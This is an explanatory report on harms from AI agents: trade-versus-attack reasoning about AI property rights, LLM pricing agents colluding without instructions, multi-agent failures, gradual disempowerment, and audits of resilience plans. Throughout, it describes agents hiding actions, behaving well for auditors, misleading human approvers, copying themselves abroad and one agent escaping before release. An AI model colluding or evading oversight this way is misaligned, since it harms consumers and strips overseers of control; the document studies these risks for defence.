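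A simple calculation shows when this might work. Let v be what the AI gains from trade each month, d the chance that the arrangement lasts another month, and G what it would gain on average by seizing what it wants. Counting this month, its expected gain from trade is v + dv + d²v and so on, which adds up to v ÷ (1 − d). Trading is better if

v ÷ (1 − d) > G

Suppose each round of trade is worth 10 to the AI (v) and attacking is worth 150 (G). If the chance of trade continuing after each round is 95%, trade is worth 200 in total and the AI has reason to keep the peace. If the chance is 90%, trade is worth only 100 and the AI does better by attacking. The AI's rights therefore have to be credible, because an AI that expects people to cancel its contracts next month has little reason to honour them now.

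The proposal assumes much more about an AI's goals than training it to obey the law does. The goals must last, concern the future, and be ones that money or contracts can help achieve. An AI that wants to prevent one particular person from switching it off may have no use for money. The proposal also assumes that the AI can't take everything at little risk, because G would then be too large for any trade to match.

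It is also unclear who would hold the property. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, and changing a copy's input text may change the goal it pursues. If Summerfield and colleagues are right that a model has no single character, the copy that signs a contract may not be the one harmed when somebody breaks it.

Property rights would also give agents money, which other safeguards try to keep from them. An agent with a bank account could pay for its own computing after its operator withdrew support. Nobody has demonstrated that current agents have lasting goals, and refusing to serve an agent without an owner is much easier to reverse than granting it property.

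## Harms that come from many agents or from no one in particular

Some harms may occur without a malicious user, a delegated task that went wrong or an agent pursuing its own goals. One kind comes from interaction, when several agents each behave acceptably but respond to one another in ways that cause harm. The other kind is structural and comes from incentives and widespread reliance on AI, when many people and companies each make sensible decisions that together produce a bad result.

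A small experiment shows how harm can build up without a serious fault at any step. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then checked how many factual questions about each article the model could still answer. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining accuracy, a loss that an editor checking a single rewrite might accept.

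### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
- Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals reach a result that they could have improved for at least one of them without making any of the others worse off.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate in a setting where people want them to compete.

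To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one driving model to move right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following Indian rules. Each rule was good on its own, but the two were incompatible, and together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

GovSim, a test in which language models share a resource such as a fishing lake, shows how agents can come into conflict. Each agent gains by catching more fish, but if they all do so, the fish run out. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from running out in only 54% of runs. When one agent starts to take too much, others often take more too.

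These experiments used older models, and better ones may fail differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, except when they must act in a split second. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its owner's interests at other people's expense.

### Pricing agents that collude without instructions

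The invented petrol stations in the earlier test cases have a real counterpart. Many German stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, a 2020 version of a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that adopting the software raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in markets with only two stations. A 28% higher margin means a much smaller rise in price. A station that made 10 cents a litre before would make 12.8 cents afterwards. Software might also raise margins by predicting demand better, so the figures are strong evidence of collusion but not proof.

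A laboratory experiment can rule out more of the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents each set prices for one of two competing firms for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could not message each other. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating, avoiding price wars or punishing a rival's price cuts.

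The researchers compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, and the monopoly price, which one owner of both firms would charge. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, when each unit cost a firm 1 to make.

| Setting | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, with a reminder that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
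| GPT-4, with the same reminder and a preference for earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, with a warning against undermining profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The GPT-5.2 test dates from February 2026, about two years after the first runs with GPT-4. Its average price was 22% above the competitive price. A few runs probably pulled this average up, since the median price was lower, at 1.72, but at that price customers would still pay 17% more than the competitive price.

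The experiment's demand formula shows why two profit-seeking agents might keep their prices up without an agreement, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns about 34 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41 in that round. But if the rival retaliates and both prices fall to the competitive level in the next round, each firm earns only about 22. Over the two rounds, the firm that cut its price earns about 63, compared with 68 if it had left its price alone.

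Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents were avoiding price wars. When they reset runs to an early round and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a substantially higher price. This is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, because the researchers changed the text and measured the effect. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so this concern is probably only part of the explanation.

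The wording of the instructions also affected prices. GPT-4 agents warned against undermining profit charged clearly more than those reminded about lower prices, though an ordinary shopkeeper might write either instruction. When one agent had the warning and the other had the reminder, both still charged more than the competitive price.

The market in this experiment was simple, with only two firms and no newcomers to undercut them. Real agents may also be able to communicate. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which language models used other means of communication to collude.

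Collusion can take forms other than rivals all raising their prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models, each selling several products, divided the market between them without communicating directly. It also describes research on online platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the same biases in customers' shopping agents. A regulator that compares only rival shops' prices would probably miss both.

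### The 2010 flash crash

Automated systems can also amplify a change that none of them started. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the day before, an increase that Hammond and colleagues attribute to high-speed trading programs. Later studies concluded that these programs did not cause the crash, but the programs contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

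A feedback loop makes such a fall possible. Suppose many programs follow the sensible rule of selling when a price drops, to limit their losses. If each $1 fall leads them to sell enough to push the price down another 50 cents, an initial $1 fall is followed by falls of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, for a total of $2. If each $1 fall causes another 90 cents, the total is $10. If each $1 fall causes another $1 or more, the price keeps falling until buyers return or somebody halts trading.

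Two features of AI agents could make these loops more common. Agents act faster than the people supervising them, so the damage may be done before anyone understands it. Many agents also run on the same few models and may react to news in the same way at the same time. An owner who tests one agent by itself would see neither problem.

### Handing over decisions one reasonable step at a time

Structural harm can take years to build up. In the threat Bernardi and colleagues describe, mentioned earlier, institutions gradually hand decisions to AI without ill will. An institution finds that AI is cheaper or better at making some decision and hands it over. Its competitors do the same. As the systems produce more work and it becomes harder to follow, people can no longer check it themselves and start to rely on AI auditors.

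In this framework, the "use" is the growing reliance on AI. The initial harm comes when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no one can oversee them effectively. The impact could be a military escalation that no commander would have chosen, or a population that has lost the skills to take those decisions back. An AI system that decides better than people on average can still sometimes make a much worse decision than a person would.

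Suppose 100 banks each save $1 million a year by letting the same AI system approve loans. If most banks use it, there is a 1% chance each year of a shared error that costs the public $20 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year, twice the banks' combined savings. But a bank that goes back to human loan officers gives up its $1 million and hardly changes the risk, so each bank has a good reason to keep using the system.

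*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People also influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.

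If AI replaced most human labour, people would lose wages, and with them much of their influence as workers and customers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to reverse the change. A company that kept humans in charge might lose business to competitors that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, and possibly go extinct, even if no AI system sought power.

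Several steps in this argument about the future are uncertain. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed fairly stable for over a century despite extensive automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. They also point out that people might still have income from investments or government payments, and live comfortably, but have little say in how the economy develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt.

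The argument is strongest as a warning about incentives. AI only has to become good enough that organisations keep finding it worthwhile to remove people from decisions, not superhuman at everything. How far that process would go is much harder to predict.

### Whether these harms need a fourth category

The case for a fourth category is that correcting any one agent's fault would not prevent these harms. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents can each serve their own users faithfully and still produce disastrous results together. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they think more categories are needed than misuse and accident.

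One objection is that these harms consist of many small acts of faulty delegation. The three questions for borderline cases support this label in the pricing case, because nobody wanted customers to overpay and the agent served its task as a reasonable reader would understand it, so the fault must lie in the task. The pricing experiment also partly supports this view, because different wording led to different prices.

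But rewriting the instructions is a poor remedy, because prices stayed well above the competitive level under every wording in the table, including the one that encouraged undercutting. An owner who asks about collusion may also get false reassurance. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. In most cases of faulty delegation, someone can find a mistake that the owner would gladly correct, but here the owner profits from the high prices.

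Another objection is that structural conditions such as competition lead to harms through the three sources, so "structural" shouldn't be listed as a fourth. For example, competition may lead a company to give its agent wide access before testing it properly, and the agent then deletes a customer's files. On this view, the deletion is a case of faulty delegation, and competition helps explain why it happened.

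That describes many cases well, but an icy road can cause a crash even when every driver is careful. In the pricing case, competition for profit can lead customers to overpay even if the owners act in good faith and the agents competently do what they were asked.

A fourth category is therefore useful, but it should be narrow. It should cover only harms that would still have happened if every person had given reasonable instructions and access, and every agent had carried out its task competently and within the rules. This test avoids the difficulty with Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk, under which the label could depend on the number of petrol stations. It also excludes the Hugging Face break-in, because although the agents there influenced one another through shared messages, each attacker broke the rules of its own task.

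The pricing case may not stay in the fourth category for long. If an owner discovers that the agents are keeping prices artificially high and leaves them running for that reason, the harm becomes malicious use, as it did when an operator knowingly let an agent cripple a competitor's server. If a regulator requires firms to test pricing agents for collusion and a firm neglects to, the harm is faulty delegation. Monitoring is especially important for harms in the fourth category because the category covers only the period before anyone could reasonably have known about them.

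Gradual disempowerment also passes the test, since each decision to rely on AI might be reasonable. Better information is less likely to change the label in this case, because the banks in the example could all fully understand the danger and still have no reason to act alone.

### Market rules, circuit breakers and limits on automation

No single owner can fix these harms, so most of the useful tools apply to a whole market or industry. A competition authority could require firms to run their pricing agents against one another in a simulated market before using them. It could also limit the prices an agent may choose. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that a larger tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, can obstruct collusion. If prices can change only in steps of 5 cents, sellers have fewer prices to settle on, but they also can't cut a price by 2 cents.

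Competition law may also need to change, because it often depends on finding an agreement between firms, and the agents in the experiment made none. Hammond and colleagues note that some collusion between AI systems may not currently be illegal. Prosecutors have started to pressure companies anyway. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

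Lawsuits by victims work less well for these harms. A negligence claim fails if every company took reasonable care. Even if several companies were careless, a court may struggle to decide how much damage each company's agent caused, unless it applies a rule like Superfund's.

Regulators could reduce the chance that many agents fail together by requiring important services to use different underlying models or to install updates at different times. If the 100 banks used four unrelated systems, an error in one might affect about 25 of them. But each system would need its own testing, and some banks would have to use one that was not the best. Using different models can also cause miscoordination, as it did between the two driving models. A sensible compromise is to standardise the rules agents need to share, such as which way to move for an ambulance, and to vary the models that follow them.

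Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control. Besides halting share trading, they could cap how many orders agents place in a minute, or return agents to an earlier strategy if they start behaving strangely. They work well against a feedback loop because they can interrupt it before people understand the cause. The main drawbacks are that a halt blocks people who urgently need to trade, and that some may rush to sell before it begins. Circuit breakers are of little use against slow harms, such as pricing agents keeping prices 20% too high for years, because there may be no sudden movement to trigger them.

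For slow harms, governments can limit which decisions AI makes. Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures at each stage of adaptation:

- As avoidance, regulators could restrict automation in some industries and government roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as a new medicine has to go through trials.
- As defence, laws could require a person to approve certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. Auditors could check other important decisions before they take effect, and the law could protect employees who report problems.
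- As remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from a critical role, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. Shared incident reports would help institutions notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

A rule that binds every competitor keeps careful firms from losing business to less careful ones. For example, a rule could require all 100 banks to keep enough loan officers to take over from the AI. It would still put them at a disadvantage against foreign banks, so some limits would need international agreement. Requiring human approval may achieve little if the person approves nearly everything without reading it, as many users of coding agents do. A bank might need to have its staff decide a sample of loans without seeing the AI's recommendation, which would maintain their skills and show how often they disagree with it.

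These limits would not by themselves prevent gradual disempowerment, which also depends on income and political power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs. That could include payments to people who lose their wages, but a payment protects someone's influence only if the government can't easily withdraw it. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

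## Checking whether an adaptation plan covers all three sources

A plan with thirty measures can still leave a source of harm uncovered if all thirty depend on catching a criminal. An auditor can look for such gaps in five steps:

1. List each measure as a specific action. "Improve security" is too vague to check, so ask what it would involve.
2. Place each measure under avoidance, defence or remedy. Keep a separate list of measures that change what an AI system can do or who can get it, because these come before adaptation.
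3. Ask whether the measure would still work if no person intended the harm.
4. Ask whether it would still work if the agent itself resisted, for example by hiding what it was doing or looking for a way round.
5. Draw a grid of the three sources and the three stages, write each measure in every cell where it would work, and look for empty cells.

Some measures against honest mistakes, such as clearer instructions, would not work against a person who intends the harm, so reviewers should also check each measure against that case.

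Suppose a hospital plans to report attacks to the police, train staff to spot fraudulent emails and back up its records every night. Reporting to the police helps only if there is a culprit. The training helps against any misleading email, but less if an agent keeps changing its approach. The backups work whatever the source, as long as the agent can't delete them. This plan leaves the avoidance cells of the grid empty for both faulty delegation and an agent's own goals. The hospital could fill part of that gap cheaply by removing its scheduling agent's permission to delete records.

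The auditor should also check what each measure depends on. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work. Similarly, a restored database is of little use to a hospital if its staff still can't log in.

### The 20 example measures in the adaptation framework

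Bernardi and colleagues illustrate their framework with 20 measures against election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. In the table, "partly" means a resisting agent could weaken the measure.

| Measure | Threat and stage | If nobody intended the harm | If the agent resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminalising election interference | Elections, avoidance | No, a court needs a culprit | No |
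| Proof of humanity for new accounts | Elections, avoidance | Yes | Partly: it may get a person to pass the check |
| Public awareness campaigns | Elections, defence | Yes | Partly: it may find a more convincing message |
| Content provenance (verifiable records of where a photo or video came from) | Elections, defence | Yes | Partly: it may steal the means of signing a fake |
| Tools that detect AI content | Elections, defence | Yes | Partly: it may revise the content until they miss it |
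| Open investigations of an election | Elections, remedy | Yes | Partly: it may have falsified records |
| Rerunning an election | Elections, remedy | Yes | Partly: it may interfere again |
| International justice agreements | Cyberterrorism, avoidance | No, apart from joint tracking | No, apart from joint tracking |
| Intrusion detection | Cyberterrorism, avoidance | Yes | Partly: it may hide |
| Cyber defence using AI | Cyberterrorism, defence | Yes | Partly: it may find a flaw nobody has repaired |
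| Information-sharing networks | Cyberterrorism, defence | Yes | Partly: nobody can share what it has hidden |
| Compensation schemes | Cyberterrorism, remedy | Yes | Yes |
| Redundant infrastructure | Cyberterrorism, remedy | Yes | Yes, if the spare system is separate |
| Rapid repair plans | Cyberterrorism, remedy | Yes | Partly: it may undo the repair |
| Limits on automating important decisions | Loss of control, avoidance | Yes | Yes, for roles it never gets |
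| Human approval of decisions | Loss of control, defence | Yes | Partly: it may mislead the person |
| Audits of AI decisions | Loss of control, defence | Yes | Partly: it may behave well for the auditor |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Loss of control, defence | Yes | Partly: staff can't report what it has hidden |
| Removing harmful AI decision-makers | Loss of control, remedy | Yes | Partly: people need a way to remove it without its help |
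| Shared incident reporting | Loss of control, remedy | Yes | Partly: nobody can report what it has hidden |

Of the 20 measures, 14 are meant for threats that involve malicious people, but only two need a human culprit. If a city's chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date by mistake, an awareness campaign may lead some of them to check the date, and a court could order a new vote. A hospital's backup generator works whether a terrorist or a badly instructed agent cut the power.

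Only three measures would work fully against a resisting agent, and none of them is a defence. The obvious defences to add are monitoring and shutdown controls that the agent can't reach, and passwords that expire soon after it steals them. The avoidance examples also have gaps. Proof of humanity makes it harder for an agent without an owner to open social media accounts, but none of the examples keeps money or computing power from it. Bernardi and colleagues' general description of avoidance does include limiting an AI system's access to the resources it needs.

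The examples also offer little to a company worried about faulty delegation. Human approval could catch some mistakes, but none of the examples limits an ordinary agent to the files its task requires. This is a gap only if someone uses the table as a checklist. Bernardi and colleagues meant it to help people think of measures, and made no claims about the merits of their examples.

The answers in the table are judgements, and "partly" can mean anything from a small weakness to a serious one. Two people should fill in the table separately and then discuss the cells where they disagree.

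### The nine recommendations

Bernardi and colleagues also make nine recommendations. Only one, sanctioning known harmful uses, needs a culprit. The other eight are harder to place by stage:

- AI literacy and the use of AI for defence are both defence.
- Incident reporting is a remedy in the authors' own table, though it helps prevent the next harm more than it repairs the last one.
- Staged release comes before adaptation in the framework, but it gives society more time to adapt.
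- Measuring risks, outside scrutiny of developers, international cooperation and investment help people choose and pay for measures at every stage.

None of the nine recommendations would directly restore a system or compensate a victim, so a government that adopted only these would have almost no measures for remedying harm.

An agent that behaves well only when it knows people are watching would weaken risk measurement and outside scrutiny. Staged release would do nothing about an agent that escapes before release, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026.

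### Whether recent plans assume only malicious use

Judging by their headings, some recent plans seem to address only malicious use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives examples of resilience measures for three specific groups of risks: biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and a group that combines crime, fake media and manipulation. No group covers mistakes or an agent's own goals.

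Most of the measures would still work if no malicious person were involved. Quarantine slows a disease whether someone released it deliberately or a laboratory's agent ordered the wrong sample. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences no matter who places the order, though a resisting agent might split its order between several companies. Offline backups are useful against all three sources. Checking customers' identities is less useful when there is no suspicious customer to find.

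The report also lists measures that apply to many risks, including human involvement that keeps important services running when AI fails because of "attacks, errors, or unexpected behaviour". Others are unemployment insurance and retraining for people who lose work to AI, which can happen without anyone doing wrong. The plan therefore covers faulty delegation fairly well, despite its headings. Its main gap is in handling agents that work against the people trying to stop them.

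Jackson, writing for the research organisation RAND in July 2026, refutes the claim more directly. He includes people who use AI to cause harm, AI systems that cause harm intentionally, and what he calls "normal AI accidents". The phrase comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson suggests measures for everyone from individuals to national governments:

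| Who acts | Example | If the agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Report misbehaving AI through a public hotline | Partly: people report only what they notice |
| Companies | Limit how fast agents can act, and keep a way to halt them | Yes, if the agent can't change the controls |
| Infrastructure operators | Keep a way to run the service without AI | Yes, if the agent can't reach it |
| State and local governments | Check in advance whether officials may cut off a site that is running a harmful agent | Partly: a copy may be running elsewhere |
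| National governments | Set clear rules on liability and insurance | Yes for paying victims, no for stopping the agent |

All five examples work even if nobody intended the harm. Jackson points out that most of his measures don't require knowing the source of an incident, which matters when the victims can't tell whether a criminal, a foreign government or an agent acting on its own is responsible. The main gap in his plan is deterrence, because he concentrates on withstanding harm and gives little attention to catching the people who cause it. A government would have to combine his measures with ordinary policing.

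Having a plan also doesn't mean it will be carried out. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Government plans are harder to audit when they state only broad aims. According to Jackson, China's AI+ policy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the US AI Action Plan calls for evaluating the national security risks of the most advanced models. None of these measures requires a culprit, but "emergency response" can't pass the fourth step until the government states who may shut down an agent and how they would do it if the agent had copied itself abroad. An auditor should mark such an item "unclear" and ask for details, because a "yes" would hide the gap.

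An auditor needs to read a whole document before deciding that it leaves out one of the three sources. The resilience chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* emphasises terrorism, cyberthreats, scams and propaganda, though it also calls for institutions that can recover from disruption of any kind. The contents list of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also has a section on assessing loss of control and a chapter on controlling AI systems, so someone who read only the resilience chapter might wrongly conclude that the document omits agents' own goals.

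Gruetzemacher's plan for regaining control has almost the opposite gap. It covers accidents and AI systems that resist control but has no category for a criminal who directs an agent, so a government couldn't use it as its only plan. He also lists several other plans for loss of control from 2025 and 2026, including two from RAND and one from the AI safety organisation Apollo, as well as a study of gaps in the British government's arrangements.

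The claim is closer to the truth for some earlier work. Simons and colleagues report that the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, published in 2025, was tried out only on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Their own version, published a year later, covers agents and includes harm that nobody intended.

Current plans therefore don't assume only malicious use, but plans for resilience contain little about agents that resist, and plans for loss of control contain little about criminals. Few organisations have time to combine two long plans, so these gaps may persist in practice even though somebody has written about each source.

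### Choosing between penalties and backups

When an audit finds several gaps, an organisation may not be able to afford to fill them all. Suppose a government expects agents to cause $100 million of damage a year and can fund only one of two programmes. Stronger penalties would cut losses from malicious use by 40% but leave other losses unchanged. Helping organisations keep tested backups would cut all losses by 25%.

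The backups save $25 million whatever the source. If malicious use causes half of the damage, penalties save 40% of $50 million, or $20 million, so the backups are better. If it causes 80% of the damage, penalties save $32 million and are better. The two programmes are equal when

0.40 × m = 0.25

where m is the share of expected loss that comes from malicious use. This gives m = 62.5%, so backups win unless malicious use causes more than 62.5% of the expected loss.

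The threshold falls if criminals delete some of the backups. If backups cut malicious losses by only 15% but still cut other losses by 25%, the programmes are equally effective when malicious use causes half of the loss.

If the government can afford both programmes, they will save less together than the sum of their separate savings. When malicious use causes half of the damage, penalties reduce the total from $100 million to $80 million. Backups then save a quarter of the remaining $80 million, or $20 million. The combined saving is $40 million, compared with $45 million if each programme acted on the original losses.

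The calculation depends on each source's share of the losses, not of the incidents. If 70 malicious incidents cost $20,000 each and 30 other incidents cost $100,000 each, malicious use accounts for 70% of the incidents but 32% of the losses. A government that confused the two shares would choose penalties when backups would save more money.

### What incident databases show

Public databases of AI incidents seem the obvious place to find the share of harms from each source. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026, and that its records can be sorted by an attacker's intent or by how the system failed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined that database with two others and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

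No published count appears to divide harms by AI agents among the three sources. AI incident databases cover AI of every kind, including facial recognition, driver assistance and faked videos, so even a reliable figure for malicious use of AI in general could be wrong for agents. The databases also define incidents differently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor separates incidents from hazards that could plausibly lead to one.

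A database's labels for those involved in an incident can also mislead someone counting culprits. Allmendinger and colleagues mention an incident in which hackers exploited an AI system that Meta was running. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, so anyone who treated every deployer as an operator would mistake the hackers for operators of the system they attacked.

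Reporting bias is a more serious problem, because people are more likely to hear about some harms than others. A theft may lead to a police report, and an agent that seems to have its own goals will probably make the news, but a company whose agent deletes the wrong files may restore them and tell nobody.

| Source | Real incidents | Chance that an incident becomes public | Incidents in the database | Real share | Share in the database |
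|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 300 | 20% | 60 | 30% | 71% |
| Faulty delegation | 680 | 2.5% | 17 | 68% | 20% |
| Self-originated goal | 20 | 40% | 8 | 2% | 9% |

If every incident does the same amount of damage, a government that trusted the database would estimate malicious use's share of incidents at above the 62.5% threshold and choose penalties. The real share is 30%, so backups would prevent more than twice as much damage as penalties. The database could also understate malicious use's share, since fraud victims may be too ashamed to report it and espionage victims may never find out.

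There is good evidence that companies seldom report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' mandatory filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This doesn't prove that they broke any rule, because the law requires them to disclose risks that matter to investors, which may not include harm to others.

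Disclosure also varied widely by type of harm. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democracy or the supply of reliable information. Structural harms may be especially easy to miss. System failures include successful attacks as well as errors, so the 67% does not measure disclosure of faulty delegation specifically.

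*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. New reporting duties will only partly help. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that under the EU AI Act, companies providing high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that, because so many harms go unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. These minimums help estimate the total but not each source's share, because the minimum may be close to the true count for one source and far below it for another. Counting news reports would be even worse for estimating shares, because the AI Incident Database has about four reports per incident on average, and famous incidents probably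 have many more.

An operator can learn more from a random sample of its own agents' sessions, since the sample doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Suppose it checks 1,000 sessions and finds eight harms from faulty delegation, two from malicious use and none from an agent's own goal. It can roughly estimate the rates of the first two. For the third, a common statistical rule gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about 3 divided by the number of sessions checked, or 0.3%. An operator with a million sessions a year could therefore have up to about 3,000 such cases, and more if the agents hid them from the reviewers.

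*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage, so planners will have to act on rough estimates for some time. They often don't need an exact share. In the budget example, backups are the better choice whether malicious use causes 20% or 50% of the loss. More research is worthwhile only if the plausible range includes the threshold at which the better choice changes.

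### The best-supported tool for each source and stage

The evidence is much better for some cells of a completed grid than for others. Nagin's review supports making punishment more likely, though it covered crime in general rather than crimes committed with agents. The YoloFS tests support holding back an agent's changes until someone accepts them, but the tests were few and small. Backups have restored real databases after agents deleted them.

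Of the tools for the three sources, those against agents' own goals have the weakest direct evidence, because no case of such harm has been confirmed in ordinary use. The main argument for them is that a control an agent can't reach doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Harms that come from many agents or from no one in particular need a separate row in the plan for market-wide rules, which have even weaker evidence.

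| Source | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Investigation and identity checks that make punishment more likely | Access limits that the attacker doesn't control | Backups that the attacker can't reach |
| Faulty delegation | Permissions limited to what the task needs | Holding changes back until someone has checked them | Tested backups and earlier versions of files |
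| Self-originated goal | Refusing accounts, money and computing to agents without a verified owner | Monitoring and shutdown controls that the agent can't reach | Shutting the agent out, then restoring from backups it can't reach |
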